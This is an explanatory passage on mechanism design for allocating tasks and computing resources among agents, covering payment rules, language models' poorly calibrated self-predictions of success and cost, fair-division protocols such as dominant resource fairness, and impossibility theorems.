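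When the buyer knows how likely each type is, the most profitable mechanism for a single task gives each report a score. The score combines the profit the agent would bring with the cost of keeping other types honest. The agent with the highest positive score gets the task. A strategy-proof version earns the buyer the same profit on average.

Private information can still greatly reduce what the buyer earns. With N agents and K possible types for each, the buyer can always earn at least 1/(NK) of what it would earn if it knew the types, but in the worst cases it can't do much better. The buyer can guarantee this share by choosing one agent and one payment in advance, then hiring that agent if its reported critical value is no higher than the payment.

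With several tasks, a best mechanism may not exist. Bollini and colleagues give an example with two agents, two tasks and two types per agent, in which the buyer can always raise its profit further by making certain assignments rarer and paying more when they succeed. With a fixed number of agents, an algorithm can get as close to the upper limit on profit as the buyer wants.

### When one agent's work depends on another's

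A more basic problem arises when one agent can't start until another has succeeded. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a buyer values a delivery at 20. One route has two legs. Agent 1 handles the first and agent 2 the second. Each leg costs 1 to attempt and succeeds half the time. Agent 1 also has a direct route, which costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten.

The two-leg route has the higher surplus, 3.5 against 1. Under a version of the rule adapted to this case, agent 2 receives 18 if the delivery succeeds and pays 2 if it doesn't. If both agents are honest, agent 2 makes 2.5 on average.

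Now suppose agent 1's leg always fails, although agent 1 reports a probability of one half. Agent 2 never gets to attempt its own leg but still pays 2 every time. It would do better to claim it can't do its leg at all, so that the buyer chooses the direct route. Honesty is therefore an ex-post Nash equilibrium but no longer a dominant strategy, because agent 2's profit depends on whether agent 1's report was true. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can be strategy-proof, individually rational and efficient when tasks depend on one another in this way and have value only in combination.

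### Checking costs as well as results

If the buyer can also verify what each agent actually spent, it can avoid large fines. Nisan and Ronen's scheduling mechanism with verification, which achieves the smallest makespan, compensates each agent for its actual work and adds a bonus tied to the overall result. Porter and colleagues adapted it to agents that may fail. Their version refunds each agent's actual cost and adds a small share of the surplus the whole group produced.

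With a share of 5 per cent, each agent in the opening example receives a bonus of 3.5 if A succeeds, when the surplus is 70, and pays 1.5 if A fails, when the surplus is −30. B receives 3 on average if it is honest and lets A do the work, but only 2.5 if it wins by lying. No agent loses more than 1.5, and the buyer keeps 54 of the average surplus of 60.

This mechanism also works for tasks that depend on one another, but it has weaknesses. Honesty is an agent's best strategy only if the other agents are honest. If A claimed 0.9 when its true probability was 0.5, B would gain by exaggerating to take the job from A. In the example, B also loses only 0.5 by lying, so a small outside benefit could outweigh the penalty. Finally, the refund depends on an accurate record of costs, which a provider may be able to inflate by billing for more work than it did.

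### Do language-model agents know their own type?

All these rules require agents to report a probability that they may not know. A contractor may have years of experience, but a language model often has no record of how it did on similar tasks. In several recent experiments, models predicted their own success before they started work.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. The models could read the code but not run it before estimating their chance of success. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to predict their success on 93 easier repairs from SWE-bench Lite. The table compares the average predictions with the actual success rates for three models from each experiment.

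| Experiment | Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues, harder tasks | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% |
| Fradkin and Krishnan, easier tasks | GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% |

Claude Opus 4.5 looks well calibrated on the easier tasks, but this may be partly luck. Its success rate was 54 points higher on the easier tasks than on the harder ones, while its prediction was only 13 points higher. Gemini's prediction was lower on the easier tasks. The two experiments used different prompts and tools, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the predictions change little with difficulty.

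An auction for a single task also requires agents to know which tasks they can do. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a model estimated a higher chance of success for a task it went on to solve than for one it failed. The figure was 62 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 for Gemini, compared with 50 for guessing. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks.

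Later models did somewhat better. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on two sets of command-line tasks in October 2026. GLM-5.2, a leading model with downloadable weights, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the other. The other two, both small, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both put their chance of success at 88 per cent, so a buyer who relied on their reports would have seen no difference between them. Over 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen never did.

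Asking an agent for its confidence again once work is under way doesn't reliably help. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell as the work went on, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failures. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long research tasks, reports that a model's stated confidence became much more informative only after the model had changed its approach for the last time.

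Models are no better at predicting their costs, which depend largely on how many tokens, or pieces of text, they process. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) had eight models estimate their token use on 500 software tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. In Fradkin and Krishnan's experiment, Gemini predicted about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

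Some of this error is unavoidable. *TokenCast* (2026) cites work showing that token use can vary up to 30-fold between runs of the same task. The completion rule still works under this random variation if agents know their average cost and don't mind risk. Consistent underestimates do harm it, because they lead agents to win jobs on which they should expect to lose money.

### What an honest mistake costs

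Suppose B sincerely believes the 0.95 it reports. The outcome is the same as in the last column of the first table. B expects to make 15 but loses 10 on average, and it takes the job from an agent that would have produced more surplus. Strategy-proofness ensures only that reporting what it believes is B's best choice by its own estimate.

The payment rule determines who bears the cost of the mistake. If payments are fixed in advance, the buyer's gain falls from 50 to 35, and B profits from its overconfidence. If payment depends on completion and B can pay its fines, B's principal bears the loss, and the buyer does better than if B had judged its own reliability correctly.

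Misallocation comes from differences in overconfidence between agents. If A and B both overestimated their chances by ten points, A would still win. But in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, some models were much more overconfident than others. If they had competed for tasks worth 100 at equal cost, each reporting its average prediction, Gemini would have won every task despite having the lowest success rate. Apart from an adjustment for the common cost, under the completion rule it would have received 30 for each success and paid 70 for each failure. It would have lost 48 per task on average.

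Even agents that are right on average can lose money through the winner's curse. If five agents of B's type make estimates that are off by up to 20 points in either direction, with every error equally likely, the second-highest report is on average 6.7 points too high. The winner's payment depends on that report, so the winner loses 6.7 on average.

Underconfident agents lose work instead. Fradkin and Krishnan turned their models' forecasts into bids in simulated auctions with a $2 penalty for failure. Each model bid the lowest price at which it expected to break even, and won if its bid was below a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. A model that puts its chance of success at 63 per cent must bid at least $1.16 to cover the expected penalties, which is more than the highest possible limit. At GPT-5.2's true success rate of 81 per cent, a bid of 48 cents plus its token costs would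 have been enough. GPT-5.2 won only 5 per cent of its auctions and made $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 if it had known which tasks it could solve. Gemini won 85 per cent and made $0.303 per task.

In principle, fines and lost income could teach agents to judge their own abilities better. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for a success and charged $1 for a failure. Half the tasks were within the models' abilities, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models could see the results of their earlier attempts.

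The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 barely adjusted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and made more money, mainly because it became more cautious. It got no better at telling which tasks it could do. All the models were also risk-averse, contrary to what the completion rule assumes. Under that rule, an underconfident agent may never get the feedback it needs, because it doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded at the jobs it lost.

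Giving models their past results has so far helped only a little. When Fradkin and Krishnan added each model's record on other tasks to its prompt, the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates fell from about 11 points to 6. Average profit in the auctions hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, because the models still couldn't tell which individual tasks they would solve.

A buyer may do better to rely on measured performance than on agents' own predictions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared ways of predicting how models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, behave on nine tests. On the test of ability, a model's predictions of how it would do in each subject had a correlation of only 0.06 with its results, or 0.43 when it could see the questions. The average results of other models had a correlation of 0.83. Models mostly found the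 same subjects hard, so each had little private information to report.

That result is about which subjects are hard, not which agent is best at a given task. Fradkin and Krishnan point out that, besides its model, an agent has tools, instructions and data that its owner can see and the buyer can't. A buyer with good records could estimate success probabilities itself and ask agents only for their costs, but those records would be of little help in judging a new agent, or one whose owner has just changed its tools.

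## Dividing tasks and computing resources without money

Inside a single organisation, there is often no buyer to pay or fine the agents. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, give the example of teams in an internet company that compete for the same machines without paying for them. Each team knows its own needs best. Without payments, the protocol can influence what agents report only through the tasks or resources it gives them.

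### Choosing in turn

The simplest protocol of this kind is *serial dictatorship*. The agents choose in a fixed order, and each takes its favourite of whatever is left. Suppose three agents must each do one of three tasks, and they rank the tasks as follows.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| B | Task 1 | Task 3 | Task 2 |
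| C | Task 2 | Task 1 | Task 3 |

If the order is A, B, C, then A takes task 1, B takes task 3 and C takes task 2. If the order is B, C, A, then B takes task 1, C takes task 2 and A gets task 3, its last choice.

An agent's report doesn't change its place in the order or what the agents ahead of it take. It determines only which of the remaining tasks the agent gets, and an honest report gets it the best of them. For example, if A prefers task 1 but claims to prefer task 2, it gets task 2 instead of task 1 when it comes first, and still gets task 3 when it comes last. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy. When the agents pick one at a time instead of submitting rankings, the protocol is also obviously strategy-proof, because an honest pick secures the best remaining task.

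If no agent is indifferent between tasks, the result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. The first agent has its favourite task, so any change to its task would hurt it. With that task fixed, the second agent has its favourite of the remaining tasks, so the same argument applies to it and to each later agent in turn.

However, the protocol does not account for how strongly each agent prefers one task to another. Suppose A needs 10 minutes for task 1 and 11 for task 2, while B needs 10 minutes for task 1 and 70 for task 2. If A chooses first, it takes task 1, and the two agents work for 80 minutes in total. Swapping the tasks would cut the total to 21 minutes, but A would work one minute longer, and B has no way to pay A for that minute.

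A fixed order is also unfair to the agent who comes last. *Random serial dictatorship* draws the order by lot, so agents with the same ranking have the same chance of getting each task. Honest reporting is best in every possible order, so it is also best before the draw. Over the six possible orders in the three-agent example, A gets task 1 half the time, task 2 one time in six and task 3 one time in three.

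The lottery can still leave every agent worse off than another lottery would. Suppose there are four agents and four tasks. A and B rank the tasks 1, 2, 3, 4, while C and D rank them 2, 1, 4, 3. A then has a 5/12 chance of task 1, 1/12 of task 2, 5/12 of task 3 and 1/12 of task 4. All four agents would do better if A and B tossed a coin for tasks 1 and 3, and C and D tossed one for tasks 2 and 4. Each agent would exchange its 1/12 chance of its second choice for an equal chance of its first, and its 1/12 chance of its fourth choice for an equal chance of its third.

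### Swapping tasks that agents already hold

Agents often start with tasks of their own and won't join a protocol that might leave them worse off. In 1974, Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published a solution called *top trading cycles* for the case where each agent holds one task.

1. Each agent points to the holder of its favourite remaining task, which may be itself.
2. Wherever the arrows form a closed loop, the agents in the loop take the tasks they are pointing to and leave.
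3. The remaining agents repeat the process until everyone has left.

At least one loop always exists, because following the arrows from agent to agent eventually leads back to an agent already visited.

Suppose A holds task 2, B holds task 3 and C holds task 1, and their rankings are those in the table above. A and B both point to C, and C points to A. A and C swap and leave with their first choices. B then points to itself and keeps task 3.

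B wanted task 1 but could not have got it by lying. An agent can obtain a task only if the holder's arrow leads back to that agent, directly or through others, and it can't change where the others point. Each agent has only one arrow, so an agent whose arrow leads to B can't be in a loop that leaves B out. Its task therefore remains available for as long as B stays. Because an agent never loses an option by waiting, it can safely point to its true favourite first and move down its list only when that task has gone.

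The result is efficient, and no agent ends up with a task it likes less than the one it started with. Honesty is harder to recognise as the best strategy than in serial dictatorship, because an agent that points to its first choice may end up keeping its original task, when pointing to its second choice might have got it the second choice at once. Li proved in a 2017 paper that with three or more agents, no step-by-step version of top trading cycles is obviously strategy-proof.

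The couriers in the earlier model could gain by lying when they swapped letters. Top trading cycles avoids this partly because it solves a simpler problem. The protocol has a record of which task each agent holds, so no agent can hide or invent one. Each agent also does exactly one task, so the effort a task takes doesn't depend on what else the agent is doing.

### Why alternating picks invites strategy

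When each agent has to take several tasks, the agents can take turns picking one. Suppose two agents divide four tasks this way, and A picks first.

| | Task P | Task Q | Task R | Task S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Cost to B | 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

If both always pick the remaining task that is the least work for them, A takes P, B takes Q, A takes R and B takes S. A's total workload is 6 and B's is 10.

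But B doesn't want P, so A can leave it until later. If A takes Q first, then B takes R, A takes P and B takes S. A's cost falls to 5, while B's rises to 17.

The trick can also leave A worse off. If B's costs for P and Q were swapped, B would respond to A's first pick by taking P. A would end up with Q and R at a cost of 9, whereas honest picking would have given it P and Q at a cost of 5. A's best first pick depends on what B wants, so A has no dominant strategy. Collecting rankings in advance and having a program make the picks doesn't prevent the trick, because A can still put Q at the top of its list.

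Letting each agent take both its tasks in a single turn restores strategy-proofness, because an agent that won't choose again has no reason to leave a good task for later. However, A would then take P and Q, the same pair it got by picking strategically. The agent that goes first keeps a large advantage, so the protocol is fair only if a lottery decides the order.

### Sharing processors and memory

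Computing resources are easier to share than whole tasks because they can be divided finely. If there is only one resource, the protocol can offer every agent an equal share and divide whatever some don't need among the rest. An agent gains nothing by asking for more than it can use.

The problem is harder with several resources, because one agent may need mostly memory and another mostly processors. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed a rule for this case in *Dominant Resource Fairness*. An agent's *dominant resource* is the one that each of its tasks uses most, measured as a fraction of the total supply. The rule gives every agent the same share of its dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

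In their example, two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so its dominant resource is processors.

A scheduler can apply the rule by always giving the next task to the user with the smaller dominant share.

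| Step | Task goes to | User 1's share of memory | User 2's share of processors | Processors in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User 1 | 2/9 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | User 2 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 3 | User 1 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 |
| 4 | User 2 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 |
| 5 | User 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 |

User 1 runs three tasks and user 2 runs two. All the processors are busy, and 4 GB of memory is left over. Both users run more tasks than they would with half the machines each, when user 1 could run 2.25 and user 2 could run 1.5.

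### Why overstating needs doesn't help

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, write the rule as a formula. Let d be an agent's need for a resource, as a fraction of the supply, divided by its need for its dominant resource. User 1's values are then 1/2 for processors and 1 for memory, and user 2's are 1 and 1/6. The dominant share x that every agent receives is

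x = 1 / (the largest total of d over all agents, for any one resource).

The totals are 3/2 for processors and 7/6 for memory, so x = 2/3.

Now suppose one agent lies, and assume that every agent needs some of every resource.

- If the lie lowers x or leaves it unchanged, the liar gets at most a share x of any resource, because no value of d exceeds 1. It therefore gets no more of its true dominant resource than before, so it can't run more tasks.
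- If the lie raises x, every other agent gets more of every resource. Less remains of the resource that had already run out. The liar needs that resource too, so it runs fewer tasks.

For example, if user 1 claims to need 2 processors per task, x falls to 1/2 and user 1 runs 2.25 tasks instead of 3. If it claims to need only 3 GB of memory, x falls to 3/5 and it runs 2.7 tasks.

### Padded and reshaped jobs

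Users do manipulate schedulers when they benefit from it. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a talk by Ghodsi and colleagues on their work, describes two cases. In the first, a cloud provider set separate quotas for "map" and "reduce" jobs, two stages of a common method for processing large datasets. Some users found that the map quota was low and ran their map work in the slots for reduce jobs. In the second, a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example at 80 per cent of capacity, so users added loops that did nothing except occupy the processor.

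The busy loops resemble the couriers' decoy letters because both are useless work that an agent can actually produce, so checking whether the work exists won't expose them. The decoy letter helped an agent by changing the odds in a lottery, while the loops helped by meeting a target that rewarded high use. The disguised map jobs were real tasks with false descriptions, which is not one of the couriers' three lies.

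Under dominant resource fairness, padding gains a user nothing because the extra use counts towards the user's share. If user 1 adds a loop that occupies a second processor during each task, it runs 2.25 tasks, the same as if it had falsely claimed to need two processors. The scheduler can therefore use measurements of what jobs consume instead of users' claims. A scheduler designed only to keep the machines as busy as possible encourages padding. In another example from the talk, two users each need 1 processor and 2 GB per task on a cluster with 100 processors and 100 GB. If one of them claims to need 2 processors, such a scheduler favours that user.

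Similar questions arise when many clients share a language model. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) tested its schedulers against a misbehaving client that made its prompts longer, in one case by adding 600 tokens before each article. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that nobody knows in advance how long a model's answer will be. Its scheduler enforces fairness using only the progress it observes, so a client can't get around the fairness limit by misstating the length. Measuring progress removes the need to trust a client's report, but it doesn't distinguish useful tokens from padding, so clients have a reason not to pad only if the extra tokens count against their share.

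### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that each agent needs resources in fixed proportions. If each of an agent's tasks needs 2 processors and 1 GB of memory, then with 1.8 GB the agent can run 1.8 tasks and cannot use more than 3.6 processors. Many programs can instead use more memory to reduce processor time, for instance by storing intermediate results, so an agent running one of them has no single ratio to report.

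Tasks must also be divisible. Parkes and colleagues show that when agents can't run part of a task, no strategy-proof rule can be efficient and also guarantee every agent at least what it would get from an equal split. They propose a rule that is efficient and keeps the equal-split guarantee but isn't strategy-proof.

The resources must also form a single pool. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) divides the same 9 processors and 18 GB between two servers: one has 1 processor and 14 GB, and the other has 8 processors and 4 GB. Each server can run only one of user 1's tasks, so user 1 cannot run three tasks while user 2 runs two. The paper's extension equalises users' shares of the whole pool within each server's limits, and it remains strategy-proof.

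The guarantee covers a single round of allocation. Sadok, Campista and Costa point out that the rule ensures fairness only while users' needs stay the same, because it ignores what each user received in the past. A scheduler could compensate users who had received little, but then each report would also affect later shares, which the proof doesn't cover. Deadlines make allocation harder too, because a task accepted now may occupy capacity that a more valuable one needs later. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) trains a neural network to decide which arriving tasks to accept, but it relies on payments to keep the reports truthful.

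The rule withstands collusion better than VCG does. Parkes and colleagues prove that the members of a group cannot all gain by misreporting. When some agents don't need every resource, though, one agent may help another by misreporting, without making itself worse off. In their example with five agents, one agent's false report raises its partner's share from 1/2 to 2/3.

False names are a bigger problem. If user 1 registers twice in the example above, the rule treats it as two users and gives each account 6/13 of the memory. User 1 then runs 4.15 tasks instead of 3, and user 2 runs 1.38 instead of 2. An organisation that uses the rule has to control who can open an account.

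### Discarding resources to keep agents honest

When agents don't need resources in fixed proportions, another approach is to choose the allocation that maximises the product of the agents' values. The couriers used the same rule to divide their savings. For a wide range of preferences, it also gives the same result as a competitive market in which everyone starts with an equal budget.

The product rule isn't strategy-proof. In the example with 9 processors and 18 GB, it gives user 1 enough for 4.09 tasks and user 2 enough for 1.64. If user 2 claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, its share of the processors rises from 55 to 60 per cent, and it runs 1.8 tasks.

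The *partial allocation mechanism*, designed by Cole and colleagues, removes this incentive by withholding part of what each agent would have received.

1. It finds the allocation with the largest product of reported values.
2. For each agent, it finds the largest product that the others could achieve if that agent were absent.
3. It divides the others' product in the first allocation by their product in the second. The agent keeps that fraction of its bundle, and the mechanism discards the rest.

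In the example, user 2 could run 3 tasks without user 1 but runs 1.64 in the chosen allocation, so user 1 keeps 1.64/3, or about 55 per cent, of its bundle. User 1 could run 4.5 tasks without user 2 but runs 4.09, so user 2 keeps 91 per cent of its bundle and runs 1.49 tasks. If user 2 overstates its memory needs, it gets a larger bundle but keeps only 80 per cent of it and runs 1.44 tasks.

The proof follows the one for VCG, with products in place of sums. What an agent finally receives is worth

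(its own value × the others' product) / (the others' product without it).

The agent's report doesn't affect the denominator, and the mechanism maximises the numerator if the agent reports honestly. The argument holds only if a fraction of a bundle is worth that same fraction of the whole bundle's value.

The mechanism guarantees each agent at least 1/e, or about 0.368, of its value under the product rule. This is because when the allocation with the largest product is replaced by any other, the percentage changes in the agents' values add up to zero or less. Removing an agent reduces its value by 100 per cent, so the others' gains add up to at most 100 per cent. With n agents in all, the others' product grows the most if they gain equally, by a factor of (1 + 1/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹. This factor is always below e, so each agent keeps more than 1/e of its bundle.

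The loss is greatest when all the agents want the same thing. If ten agents share one resource, each keeps only 39 per cent of its tenth. The loss can be small when they want different things. Suppose two agents share two machines, and one values the first machine at 9 and the second at 1, while the other's values are the reverse. The product rule gives each agent its preferred machine, and each keeps 90 per cent of it, worth 8.1. An equal split of both machines would give each agent a value of 5.

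For needs in fixed proportions, dominant resource fairness can be far better.

| Rule | User 1's tasks | User 2's tasks | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2.25 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Largest product | 4.09 | 1.64 | No |
| Partial allocation | 2.23 | 1.49 | Yes |

In this case, both users would be slightly better off with an equal split than with the partial allocation mechanism.

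Cole and colleagues also prove that no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee every agent more than half of its value under the product rule, so there is limited room for improvement. A second mechanism of theirs does much better when many agents compete for few items and each agent values a bundle at the sum of its values for the items in it. It guarantees every agent at least 10/11 of its value under the product rule if the price of every item in the competitive market would be at least ten agents' entire budgets.

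### Letting agents keep their current share

An organisation may know which tasks each agent does well but not which ones it finds burdensome. Valenzuela-Stookey (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice*, gives the example of a hospital that wants to reassign cases among doctors. The hospital has records of their performance, but doctors will resist a new system that gives them a workload they like less. In the model, each agent therefore has the right to keep its current assignment, the *status quo*.

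Suppose an agent currently does 10 coding jobs and 10 writing jobs. The organisation offers it three options:

- keep the current assignment;
- take on extra coding jobs, and give up one writing job for each;
- give up coding jobs, and take on two writing jobs for each.

The agent chooses an option, and the organisation then decides how many jobs to exchange at that rate. It may exchange none, for example if no other agent will take the opposite side of the trade.

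If a coding job is less work for the agent than a writing job, only the second option can help it. If a coding job is more work than two writing jobs, only the third can. Otherwise, neither exchange helps, and the agent should keep what it has. The agent can never end up worse off than it started by choosing the right option, or better off by choosing a wrong one. The choice is therefore obviously strategy-proof, and the agent can make it without knowing anything about the other agents or how the organisation will decide.

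The exchange rates are essential. Suppose an agent could take on an extra coding job and give up two writing jobs, or give up a coding job and take on one writing job. If it found a coding job as burdensome as 1.5 writing jobs, it would gain from either exchange. The better choice would depend on how many jobs the organisation then exchanged, which the agent doesn't know.

Valenzuela-Stookey proves that menus of this kind are essentially the only obviously strategy-proof mechanisms among those in which agents choose from sets of possible assignments. With k types of task, a menu needs at most k + 1 options. The organisation risks nothing by offering these menus, because it can always keep the current assignment.

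Asking agents to choose from a menu is usually worthwhile. Without information about their preferences, the organisation can't safely change an assignment, since some agent might dislike it. Under mild conditions, some menu improves on the status quo whenever agents differ in performance and their preferences are uncertain. One condition is that every agent currently does some of each type of task. Finding the best menu remains a hard computational problem.

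These menus protect each agent's current position but don't keep workloads equal. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) describes foster care agencies in the United States that insist on equal workloads. Many give each new case to the caseworker who has gone longest without one. Because this rotation ignores caseworkers' preferences, they can't gain by misreporting them, but cases often go to the wrong people. Highsmith's alternative lets caseworkers use play money to buy chances of receiving future cases, and adjusts their budgets to keep workloads balanced in the long run. It is efficient, and the gains from lying become negligible, though not zero, in large markets with random preferences. Highsmith proves that no mechanism can be efficient, balanced in the long run and strategy-proof.

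## What no strategy-proof protocol can achieve

Most of the protocols so far sacrifice something to make agents report honestly. VCG overpays, for example, and the partial allocation mechanism discards resources. A few theorems show that some losses of this kind are unavoidable. But each theorem rests on assumptions, and a task protocol can often drop one of them.

### One decision for everybody

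Suppose five agents must choose one of three data centres, X, Y or Z, for a shared job. Two agents rank X first, two rank Y first, and the fifth ranks them Z, Y, X. Each agent votes for one centre, and ties go to the earlier letter. If the fifth agent votes honestly for Z, X wins the tie with Y, and the agent gets its last choice. If it votes for Y instead, Y wins.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on strategy-proof voting rules. Their theorem covers any rule that picks exactly one of three or more outcomes, as long as every outcome wins under some set of reports and agents may rank the outcomes in any order. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks the favourite of one particular agent.

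*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves the theorem using groups of agents with a kind of veto. A group is *blocking* if the rule never chooses an outcome when all the group's members prefer the same alternative to it. Under a strategy-proof rule that meets the theorem's conditions, the group of all agents is blocking. If you divide the agents into two groups, one of the two is blocking. If two groups are blocking, so is the group of agents who belong to both.

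The last of these facts is the surprising one, and it requires a third outcome. Suppose two groups are blocking and the agents report these rankings.

| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both groups | X, Z, Y |
| Only in the first group | Y, X, Z |
| Only in the second group | Z, Y, X |
| In neither group | Y, X, Z |

Z can't win because everyone in the first group prefers X to Z, and Y can't win because everyone in the second group prefers Z to Y. X therefore wins, although only the agents who belong to both groups prefer it to Y. As *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) notes, a strategy-proof rule of this kind must also be monotonic: if rankings change, the winning outcome still wins as long as no other outcome moves from below it to above it in anyone's ranking. Monotonicity extends the result from these rankings to all others.

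When a blocking group is split in two, one of the parts is always blocking. Either the first part is blocking, or the group of all agents outside it is. If the outside group is blocking, so is its overlap with the original group, which is the second part. Repeated splitting therefore ends with a single agent, a dictator, who can veto everything except its own favourite.

Randomising the rule helps only a little. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), Gibbard showed in 1977 that a strategy-proof and efficient randomised rule must be a lottery over dictators. Drawing the dictator at random is fair before the draw, but it can't select a compromise that is everybody's second choice.

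Task protocols can most easily drop the theorem's assumption that agents may rank the outcomes in any order. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) derives the theorem as the special case of an allocation problem in which all agents must receive the same object. If three agents instead each take a different one of three tasks, there are six possible assignments, but an agent that cares only about its own task is indifferent between the two that give it task 1. With rankings restricted in this way, top trading cycles is strategy-proof and has no dictator.

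Payments also restrict preferences, because an outcome then includes what each agent receives, and no agent prefers a smaller payment for the same work. VCG relies on the stronger assumption that an agent's payoff is its payment minus its cost.

### Why efficient payments don't add up to zero

VCG belongs to a family of payment rules named after Theodore Groves. As before, let R(x) be the others' total reported cost in allocation x. A Groves rule pays the agent h − R(x), where h may be any amount that depends only on the others' reports. VCG sets h to what it would cost the others to do all the tasks without the agent.

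Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that every efficient mechanism with dominant strategies belongs to this family. The idea is easiest to see by holding the others' reports fixed. The agent's payment p(x) can depend on its own report only through the allocation, or it would send whichever report paid more for the same work. Now let the agent's true costs, c, vary until two allocations x and y have the same total cost:

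R(x) + c(x) = R(y) + c(y).

A tiny change in the agent's costs now switches the efficient choice from one to the other. For honesty to be best on both sides of the switch, the agent must earn the same either way:

p(x) − c(x) = p(y) − c(y).

Adding the two equations gives p(x) + R(x) = p(y) + R(y), so this sum is the same for every allocation. It is the h in the Groves formula. The argument assumes that costs can vary without gaps.

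The two economists also showed that these payments can't balance the budget in general. Suppose either A or B must do a task, and they can pay each other but have no outside source of money. Each agent's cost of doing the task can be anything from 1 to 2. Let A's h be f(b), where b is B's cost, and let B's h be g(a), where a is A's cost. The agent that does the task receives its h, and the other receives its h minus the worker's cost. For the payments to sum to zero, f(b) + g(a) must equal the lower of the two costs.

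| A's cost | B's cost | Condition for a balanced budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | f(1) + g(1) = 1 |
| 2 | 2 | f(2) + g(2) = 2 |
| 1 | 2 | f(2) + g(1) = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | f(1) + g(2) = 1 |

The first two conditions add up to 3 and the last two add up to 2, but both pairs contain the same four numbers, so no f and g satisfy all the conditions.

The agents can keep both efficiency and honesty if they give up some money. For instance, setting f and g to 0.5 never creates a deficit. If A's cost is 1.6 and B's is 2, A does the task and receives 0.5, while B pays 1.1. The remaining 0.6 has to go to somebody whose reports don't affect the result, because if A or B received it, they would have a reason to increase it through their reports.

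Another option is to require only that honesty be a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, credit Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet with an efficient, budget-balanced mechanism of this kind. However, an agent that knows its own type may expect to lose by taking part.

### One agent outsources a task to another

Agents with different owners can usually refuse to take part, which makes the conflict worse. Suppose a client agent could do a task itself at cost v, and a contractor could do it at cost c. Each knows only its own cost. Outsourcing is efficient whenever v is greater than c. If v and c are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the contractor is cheaper half the time, by 1/3 on average, so the available gain averages 1/6 per task.

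Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can capture all the gains from trade without a subsidy, even if honesty only has to be an equilibrium. They assume that both sides are risk-neutral, that v and c are independent, that each can take any value in its range, and that the two ranges overlap. They also require that each side, knowing its own number, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.

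The proof compares neighbouring types. A client whose v is higher by a small amount d could send the report of the lower type and gain an extra d whenever the two sides trade. To keep it honest, the mechanism must let its expected profit rise by at least d times the chance of trade. Under an efficient rule with these uniform costs, a client with value v trades with probability v. Its expected profit must therefore be at least

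∫₀ᵛ t dt = v²/2,

which averages 1/6 over all clients. By the same argument, the contractor also needs 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but outsourcing creates only 1/6, so somebody else has to supply the other 1/6.

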